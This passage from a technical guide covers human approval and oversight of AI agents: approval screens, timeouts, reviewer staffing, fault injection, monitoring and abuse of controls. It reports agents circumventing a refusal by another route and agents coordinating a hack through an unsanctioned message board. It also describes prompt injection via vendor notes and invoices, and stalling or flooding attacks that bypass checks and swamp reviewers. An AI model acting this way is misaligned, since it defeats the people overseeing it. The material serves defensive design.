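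An approval request needs to show more than the next action, because that action can look harmless by itself. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

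Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
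| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. It is uncertain whether rearranging that information helped further. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals, with an interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Half of the requests were forbidden, a far higher share than a clerk would normally see, so the volunteers had more reason than usual to be suspicious. Even so, they approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions on the best screen.

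That screen quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. It also states the combined effect in one place, in this case that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, with links to the recorded events. A monitoring program supplies these facts, so they don't depend on the agent's account. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends showing a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. The reasoning should come last, because an agent misled by hidden instructions may give a convincing reason for the wrong action.

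*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the request should also show whether the action can be undone. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The program that makes the tool calls therefore has to store a refusal as a restriction that also covers other routes to the same result.

An approval should apply only to the action the person saw on the screen. If the amount or recipient changes afterwards, the agent has to ask again. *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* recommends recording a specific answer, such as approval to proceed with a named vendor, because a bare "yes" is hard to interpret hours later.

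### When nobody answers

A person may be slow to answer because they are in a meeting, on holiday or unaware of the request, so the wait needs a timeout based on when the action is due. Suppose an agent asks at 10:00 to make a payment that is due at 17:00 and can take an hour to go through. The request can go to the clerk until 12:00, to a backup until 14:00 and to a manager until 16:00. If each independently has a 70% chance of answering within two hours, there is about a 97% chance that someone answers by 16:00. The backups add almost nothing if all three people are at the same company event.

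The first answer should settle the request, and the system should then withdraw it from everyone else. An approval that arrives after the final timeout must have no effect. Otherwise, the clerk could approve a payment at 18:00 that the system refused at 16:00.

The wait for a person also needs its own time limit. If the agent's 30-minute hard timeout includes the wait, the program can mistake a clerk's lunch break for a hung run. The program should save the agent's state and free its slot until the answer arrives. According to Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, a waiting task holds no worker slot from version 3.3 onwards. On AWS's AgentCore Runtime, code that waits for a reviewer can block the program's health check, and the session then ends after 15 minutes. Running the wait in a separate thread avoids this.

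When the last timeout expires, the system needs a default.

| If nobody answers | When it suits | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | A wrong action would cost more than a delay | The delay itself causes the loss |
| Proceed | The action is easy to reverse and delay is costly | The check disappears when reviewers are busiest |
| Ask someone else | Time remains and a qualified backup exists | The last backup does not answer either |
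| Keep waiting | Nothing depends on the answer | Everyone forgets the task |

Asking someone else and waiting only postpone the choice between refusing and proceeding. Let q be the chance that the proposed action is wrong. Proceeding does less expected harm if

q × harm of a wrong action < (1 − q) × harm of not taking a right one.

Suppose the agent asks to pay €4,000 to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. If there is a 5% chance of fraud and a late payment costs €40, paying without an answer has an expected cost of 0.05 × €4,000 = €200. Refusing has an expected cost of 0.95 × €40 = €38, so refusal is the right default.

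Now suppose the €4,000 payment will go out automatically at 17:00, and the agent asks to hold it because the new details look suspicious. Even if the agent is wrong 80% of the time, holding the payment costs 0.8 × €40 = €32 on average, while refusing the request costs 0.2 × €4,000 = €800. Refusal is the dangerous default here because it lets the payment go out. A cap on how many payments the agent can hold without an answer would keep a faulty agent from stopping them all.

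An agent has little reason to wait for an answer if the action can safely go ahead without one. AWS's guidance on tiered oversight has a middle tier for such actions, between those that need no review and those that need approval, in which the agent proceeds and notifies a person. The payment hold belongs in that tier.

For critical actions, AWS recommends a time window, a backup reviewer and a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. For changes to the agents themselves, AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* allows automatic approval of low-risk changes after a timeout, but sends higher-risk changes to a backup. According to tianpan.co, proceeding without a response is almost always wrong, and the request can instead move into a normal work queue for people, with the customer told about the move. AWS also recommends a dead-letter queue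 for processes that time out, so an unanswered approval request can end up there.

Frameworks often leave the default to the developer. In AG2, a framework for multi-agent systems, the input_required_timeout setting limits how long the client waits for a person's reply when a remote agent asks for input. According to AG2's *Advanced*, the default is None, so the client waits indefinitely. If a limit is set and passes, the orchestrator should also cancel the remote task, which may otherwise stay paused. An example in AG2's *Human in the Loop* gives a person 60 seconds to confirm a database query and runs the query only if the answer is "yes". That is long enough for someone at the keyboard but too short for a clerk with other work.

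In Langflow, an unanswered request takes a fallback path only if the developer has enabled that path. Agno can approve a request automatically after the timeout, but its *HITL Timeout Example* explains that Agno checks the timeout only when something continues the run. Otherwise, the request stays open, however short the timeout.

### How many people the queue needs

The table shows how much work the earlier dead-letter estimates create at 1,000 invoices a day and 15 minutes per dead letter.

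| Timeout | Dead letters a day | Clerks' time | Clerks' time if 5% of invoices are poison tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 minutes | 86 | 21.5 hours | 33 hours |
| 30 minutes | 14 | 3.5 hours | 16 hours |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 2 hours | 14.5 hours |

A clerk who can spend six hours a day on the queue clears 24 dead letters. Without poison tasks, the company needs four clerks if the timeout is 12 minutes and one if it is 30 minutes. By the earlier formula, the longer timeout adds less than three minutes to the expected time for each invoice, but it saves 18 hours of clerks' work a day. The people who review dead letters should therefore have a say in the agents' timeouts.

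An agent system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many human reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its tasks and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 tasks a day and 15 minutes per review, the first system would need 24 more hours of reviewers' time each day.

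Little's law relates the backlog to the waiting time. In a stable queue,

average number waiting = arrivals per day × average wait in days.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies Little's law to human review as wait = backlog ÷ throughput. If 30 invoices enter the dead-letter queue each day and a clerk clears 24, the backlog grows by six a day. After 16 days it reaches 96, and a new invoice waits 96 ÷ 24 = 4 days. If the queue keeps messages for only four days, it then starts deleting invoices before the clerk reaches them.

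Waits become long well before arrivals reach capacity, because requests come in bunches. *SARC* (2026) treats approvals as a queue with random arrivals and varying review times. For a single reviewer, its formula simplifies to

average wait = u ÷ (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of requests per hour, μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, and u = λ ÷ μ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With an average review of 15 minutes, μ is 4.

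| Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes |

When a reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is longer than the two hours each person had in the payment example, so many requests would escalate even though everyone was working normally. Two equally busy reviewers sharing one queue would reduce the average wait to just over an hour.

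*SARC* points out that the rule for what to escalate determines how many tasks reach reviewers, so a company must set the rule and its staffing together. When as many tasks arrive as reviewers can handle, the company can add reviewers, escalate less, prohibit the action or refuse by default. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Pausing agents is usually the quickest option and keeps the backlog from growing while the company finds more people.

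The owner of the queue should watch both its length and the age of its oldest item. tianpan.co contrasts a queue of two requests that are eight hours old because the reviewer is on holiday with a queue of forty that all arrived in the last ten minutes. An alarm based only on length would miss the two old requests.

### When two agents wait for two people

Approvals can also create a circular wait, or deadlock. *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars*, from tianpan.co, gives an illustrative case in which two agents need information from each other and a different person must approve each request. Priya gets hers in a chat channel and Marcus gets his in a ticket system. Neither knows about the other, and the work hangs for 19 hours.

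The payment agent might lock an invoice and ask for the revised price of an order. Priya won't approve the request until she sees why the price changed, which only the purchasing agent can explain. The purchasing agent has locked the order and is waiting for Marcus, who first wants to see the invoice that the payment agent has locked. All four are now waiting on one another in a circle.

The post applies four conditions for deadlock that date from 1971. Only one party can use a resource at a time, each party keeps what it has while it waits, nobody can take it away, and the parties wait on each other in a circle. Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. The second is usually the simplest to remove, by having an agent save its work and release its locks before it asks for approval.

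A program can run the earlier check for circular waits whenever someone adds a wait. It can detect that the payment agent is waiting for Priya, but not that Priya is waiting for an explanation from the purchasing agent. The approval form therefore needs a "waiting for" option as well as "approve" and "refuse", so that she can record that wait.

If reviewers don't use that option, only a timeout can reveal the problem. AWS recommends treating any wait past a set limit as a possible deadlock and responding automatically, by reassigning the task, notifying a person or both. Sending Priya's request to her backup would not help, because the backup doesn't have the explanation either. The notice should show both requests to one person, who can answer them together. If the program ends the deadlock itself, it should cancel only one request, since two agents that give up and retry at the same moment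 can deadlock again.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Before AI agents existed, research on industrial control and aviation found that reliable automation makes operators monitor it less and leaves them less able to take over when it fails. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it. Studies of computer security found a related problem, often called alert fatigue, in which people who see many similar warnings or consent requests start to accept them out of habit. These findings come from people who watched gauges or clicked through dialogs, so they make the danger plausible for AI agents but don't measure how large it is.

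Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

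Anthropic published these figures to promote that check, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose. But in this comparison the human reviewers would have added little, because they refused only six commands that the automated check allowed. Those refusals would have raised the combined rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

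The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of forbidden actions even with the barest screen. The tasks differed, so this result is not directly comparable with the one from Anthropic's testers. One likely reason for the gap is that the volunteers only had to review actions, while Anthropic's testers had to interrupt other work to do so. If so, a clerk whose job is to review requests should do better than an employee who gets them during other work.

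Fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked to approve every action allowed those seven 40.3% of the time on average. Much of this was harmless. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed, and the approval rate for the other six was 32%.

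Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because people who chose "never" for an action did not see the request and so were not counted. Yan also assigned some participants to this group without randomization. The result is still evidence against the assumption that reducing requests is enough.

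Finished work is hard to check as well. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers code from an agent that sometimes contained a fault the standard tests did not catch. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. A reviewer's confidence is therefore no substitute for a check, and rewarding clerks for clearing dead letters quickly may make their decisions worse.

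Too many requests can also lead people to turn off the check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do to the files.

A high approval rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is usually right. tianpan.co suggests looking at speed too, and treats 99% approval in under five seconds as a sign that nobody is reading. Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers more directly by inserting known errors into the queue and measuring how many they catch under their normal load. These test errors may raise reviewers' attention only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a visible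 failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they are some reason to spread test errors through the day instead of running one exercise a month. The program that makes payments must recognise and block each test request, so that no money is sent if a reviewer approves one.

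## Testing the limits, and what they cannot stop

Operators can test the limits on agents much as they test reviewers, by causing a fault on purpose and checking what happens, which engineers call fault injection. A search of the source code can find a loop that has no limit, but it can't show that an existing limit works. A developer may have entered a timeout in the wrong unit, or the timeout may end the wait without stopping the run, and neither mistake is visible until an agent hangs.

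### Five faults to cause on purpose

The tests need copies of the company's systems, including a stand-in for the payment service that records every request it receives. A small program between the agent and its tools can cause the faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes one for MCP that can delay or alter a tool's reply without changing the agent or the server. The program logs every call and picks faults from a fixed random seed, so a reviewer can repeat the same sequence of faults after a repair.

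| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result | Log entry that proves it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hang | Never return the reply to one tool call | The run ends at the hard timeout and frees its slot | The timer's own record of the stop, with no later tool call from that run |
| Late answer | Hold a finished result until the orchestrator has started a new attempt | The orchestrator stores the result without overwriting newer work | "Late result, not applied", with the numbers of both attempts |
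| Double answer | Deliver the same payment request twice | The supplier receives one payment | One payment at the payment service, and a second request marked as a repeat of the same key |
| Loop | Make a tool's reply always call for another search | The step cap or time limit ends the run | The reason for the stop, and a total of calls that includes any restarts |
| Crash after acting | End the agent's process after the payment but before the reply | The restarted program finds the payment and records it as done | "Request sent" before the crash, "payment found" after it, and one payment at the service |

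The last test is easy to get wrong because the correct result depends on when the agent crashes. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the expected result of a crash is that the orchestrator reassigns the task. That is right if the agent crashed before paying, but if it crashed afterwards, a new agent that starts the task again may pay twice. A reviewer should therefore crash the agent once before the payment and once after it.

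A test proves nothing if the fault it was meant to cause never happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) set aside 500 trials on each of two computers because no record confirmed that a reply had been lost or delayed, then ran a new set with such records. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that solves this problem by marking the affected step in the run's log with the type of fault and the rule that triggered it. The rest of the log keeps its usual structure, so a reviewer can compare the run step by step with one that had no fault.

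One successful test is weak evidence, as with replays of a dead letter. If a fault leads to a double payment 5% of the time, it takes 59 tests to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. The tests should use different invoices, since 59 runs of the same one may all take the same path.

Testing with the real limits is slow, because an invoice that hangs on all three attempts takes up to 99 minutes to reach the dead-letter queue. A company can test with limits of a few seconds after every code change, and with the real limits less often. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends testing at least monthly and blocking a release that fails. For each fault, the company should write down beforehand which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. AWS also suggests quarterly exercises in which staff cause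 failures and practise their response.

### What published tests have found

Netflix popularized this kind of testing for ordinary software as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) was an early attempt to apply it systematically to agents, and several larger studies followed within the year.

Xu studied the fifth fault in the table by replaying 96 recorded model responses through a program that carries out agents' tool calls, in 7,513 trials on each computer. The actions were adding an alert, updating a ticket and changing the status of a case. The full version of the program records each action before sending it and attaches an idempotency key. After a fault, it checks with the receiving system whether the action took place, a step called reconciliation.

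In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full version never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. Xu then turned off only reconciliation. The program still never repeated an action, but after all 100 crashes that followed an action, it could not tell whether the action had happened. A reviewer who counted only double payments would have passed this version, even though a clerk would have had to look up 100 payments.

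In the simpler versions, no status change happened twice when a reply was lost or late. The receiving system allowed the change only from a particular earlier status, so the second request failed. A payment tool can use the same protection by paying an invoice only if its status is "unpaid", provided it checks and changes the status in a single operation.

The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. This hardly matters for an agent that spends ten minutes on an invoice, since even the slower computer handled three actions a second. A more serious problem appeared when Xu made the program fail to write its evidence of an action. In 75 of 100 such trials, the action stayed unresolved because the program did not mark it as complete. Xu built all the versions and used only 24 test cases, so the results show what each mechanism does but not how often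 a company would need it.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested messages between agents on a much larger scale. It used 100 tasks from online shopping, website administration, forums, software repair and office work, with three models and three ways of connecting the agents. The main experiment scheduled 16,200 faults, such as lost, late, outdated or incomplete messages, and 15,882 took effect. Of the runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. Some of these would have failed anyway, and a correct answer could count as a failure if the required evidence was missing.

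The arrangement of the agents strongly affected how often runs with a fault succeeded. About 3% succeeded when each result had only one route to the agent that made the final decision, and 53% succeeded when the worker also sent its evidence directly to that agent. The second route helped only if the fault struck after the worker had produced the evidence. Adding the route rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%. None of the three models was among the strongest available, so a more capable one might do better.

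Zhou and colleagues also tested two repairs. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for those two faults, but did little for incomplete or altered evidence. Checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed most of the remaining cases. The two repairs fixed entirely different runs, so a system needs both.

A short delay can also grow. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system where agents write software together. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average. ChatDev's running time also varies without any fault, so part of the increase may be chance. In a simple system with two agents, the same delay added 1.3 seconds. An operator who sets a timeout by adding up the expected delays should therefore also test the whole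 chain.

### Four measures to watch

Tests show how a system handles the faults that someone thought of. Measurements from daily operation can reveal others.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What a rise suggests | What a fall can hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature stops | Let a supervised sample run past the timeout and count how many finish | A slower model, busier servers or harder tasks | A timeout that is now too long, so that hung runs last longer |
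| Work after cancellation | Count model and tool calls after the stop, per cancelled run | The stop does not reach sub-agents or background scripts | Calls that no longer pass through the logging program |
| Age of the oldest dead letter | Measure from when the task first entered any queue | Nobody is dealing with the difficult cases | Dead letters that the broker deleted |
| Tasks without a final state | Compare the tasks created with those accounted for | Lost messages, failed log writes or expired records | A clean-up program that marks lost tasks as failed |

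Work that agents do after cancellation needs two thresholds. A few more model calls cost little, so an operator can watch the average. But the operator should investigate any payment made after cancellation, even if the average is falling.

The alarm for the oldest dead letter should go off well before the broker deletes it. If the broker keeps dead letters for four days, an alarm at two days leaves time to act. If the oldest letter's age suddenly drops, the operator should check that someone recorded a decision for each item that left the queue.

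Missing tasks cause no error message, so the operator has to calculate their number:

missing tasks = tasks created − tasks with a final state − dead letters − tasks still within their limits.

Suppose 1,000 invoices arrived. If 960 have a final state, 14 are dead letters and 21 are still within their limits, five are missing. Tasks waiting for a person count as within their limits only until that wait expires. If the number of dead letters falls while the number of missing tasks rises, the system is probably losing failed tasks before they reach the queue.

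The operator should also trace payments back to their tasks and look for any that belong to no finished task. Xu calls these orphaned effects. When Xu removed the program's record of actions, all 170 actions in one comparison were orphaned.

### Harm that stays within the limits

A time limit caps the damage only if something else caps how fast the agent can cause it. An agent that can make ten payments a minute, each of up to €4,000, could send €1.2 million within a 30-minute timeout. Cutting the timeout to 15 minutes would still allow €600,000 and would stop many healthy runs. A €20,000 cap on total payments per run limits the loss directly, whatever the timeout.

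Wrong results that arrive on time are harder to limit. Zhou and colleagues examined 8,335 failed runs with complete records and counted those in which the system continued with no immediate sign of a fault.

| Fault | Failures without an immediate sign |
| --- | --- |
| Deadline passed | 0% |
| Request never arrived | 2.3% |
| Outdated message | 10.0% |
| Altered content | 26.3% |
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |

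Timeouts therefore detect late messages well, but they don't help with a message that arrives on time with three of its fields missing. Tests with AgentChaos (2026), a toolkit that injects faults into model calls, are consistent with this. Its developers report that cut-off and empty replies spread silently, and that attempts to diagnose cut-off replies were right only 4.3% of the time.

As a system gets better at handling visible faults, silent faults make up a larger share of the remaining failures. In Zhou and colleagues' more robust arrangement, they accounted for 52% of those failures, compared with 18% to 19% in the other two arrangements. The defence is to check the content with ordinary code, as with the count of invoice lines, and to fetch missing data again from its source. This works only while a sound source remains. When the same fault reached every route, none of 18 runs recovered.

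A limit also has no effect on messages that bypass the program enforcing it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Hop limits and expiry times in an official task queue would not apply to messages on such a board.

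The defence is to block every route between agents except the monitored one. Network access is the obvious route, but agents can also leave notes for each other in a shared folder, a calendar or the comment field of an invoice. A reviewer can test this by telling one agent to leave a harmless note and another to look for it. If the second agent finds the note, the operator has to block that route or apply the limits and logging used on the monitored route.

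### Turning the controls against the system

An attacker who knows how a system reacts to a timeout or a full queue can cause one deliberately. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, includes related dangers in its top ten for agents: insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and confident explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions (OWASP, 2025).

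The first kind of abuse is stalling. Suppose a thorough fraud check has two minutes to finish, and the system falls back on a quick check of the amount if time runs out. A dishonest supplier can then avoid the thorough check by sending an invoice that takes too long to process. *LumiMAS* (2025), a study of monitoring for multi-agent systems, tested attacks that slowed agents down, for example by making a model produce output that the surrounding program could not read. Zealynx, a security company, lists fallback paths that bypass a policy as a common form of cascading failure.

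A fallback may do less than the normal process, but it must never allow an action that the normal process would block. If the fraud check times out, the invoice should wait or go to a clerk. This strictness need not slow the system down. In Xu's study, a version that rejected actions without valid authorization blocked all 100 unauthorized actions and ran as fast as a version that allowed them all. A reviewer can add a test that makes the fraud check hang and confirms that no payment goes out.

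The second kind is flooding. If a clerk clears 24 dead letters a day and an attacker sends 240 invoices designed to fail, the backlog is ten days long. With a four-day retention period, the broker may delete genuine dead letters before anyone reads them. The clerk may also start approving requests without reading them. OWASP's list of threats, as condensed in Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026), has a separate entry for flooding human oversight. Another entry, in Iternal's *AI Agent Security Checklist*, covers deliberately exhausting computing capacity, which agents make worse when they create further tasks.

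A quota for each sender keeps one supplier from filling the queue. An attacker can pose as many suppliers, so new and unverified senders should share a single quota. The system should hold invoices over the quota in a separate store. If it deleted them, an attacker could get rid of genuine invoices by using up the shared quota. High-value payments need their own queue and reviewer. SecureFlag, in its summary of OWASP's advice on cascading failures, also recommends quotas and circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the one that acts, and a pause when commands spread unusually fast. It suggests watching for a gradual shift towards more approvals and fewer checks, which could be the first visible effect of an overloaded reviewer.

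The third kind is the attack mentioned earlier, in which hidden instructions in a failed invoice reach a second agent that sorts the dead-letter queue. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of OWASP's advice, recommends treating all outside data as untrusted, marking clearly where instructions end and data begins, and considering a separate model call to check or summarise the data.

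These measures reduce the risk, but a model can still follow an instruction inside the marked data, and a summary can repeat that instruction. The stronger defence is to limit what the second agent receives and can do. For most sorting, it needs only the error code, the step that failed and the sender's number, all of which ordinary code can supply. If it has to read the invoice, it should have no access to the network, the code or the replay function, and should choose its answer from a fixed list, such as "unreadable file" or "order not found". A hostile invoice could then at worst be put in the wrong category. To test this, a reviewer can queue a dead letter containing an instruction to perform a harmless but forbidden action, such as replaying a dummy task, and check in the log that the agent either did not attempt it or was refused.
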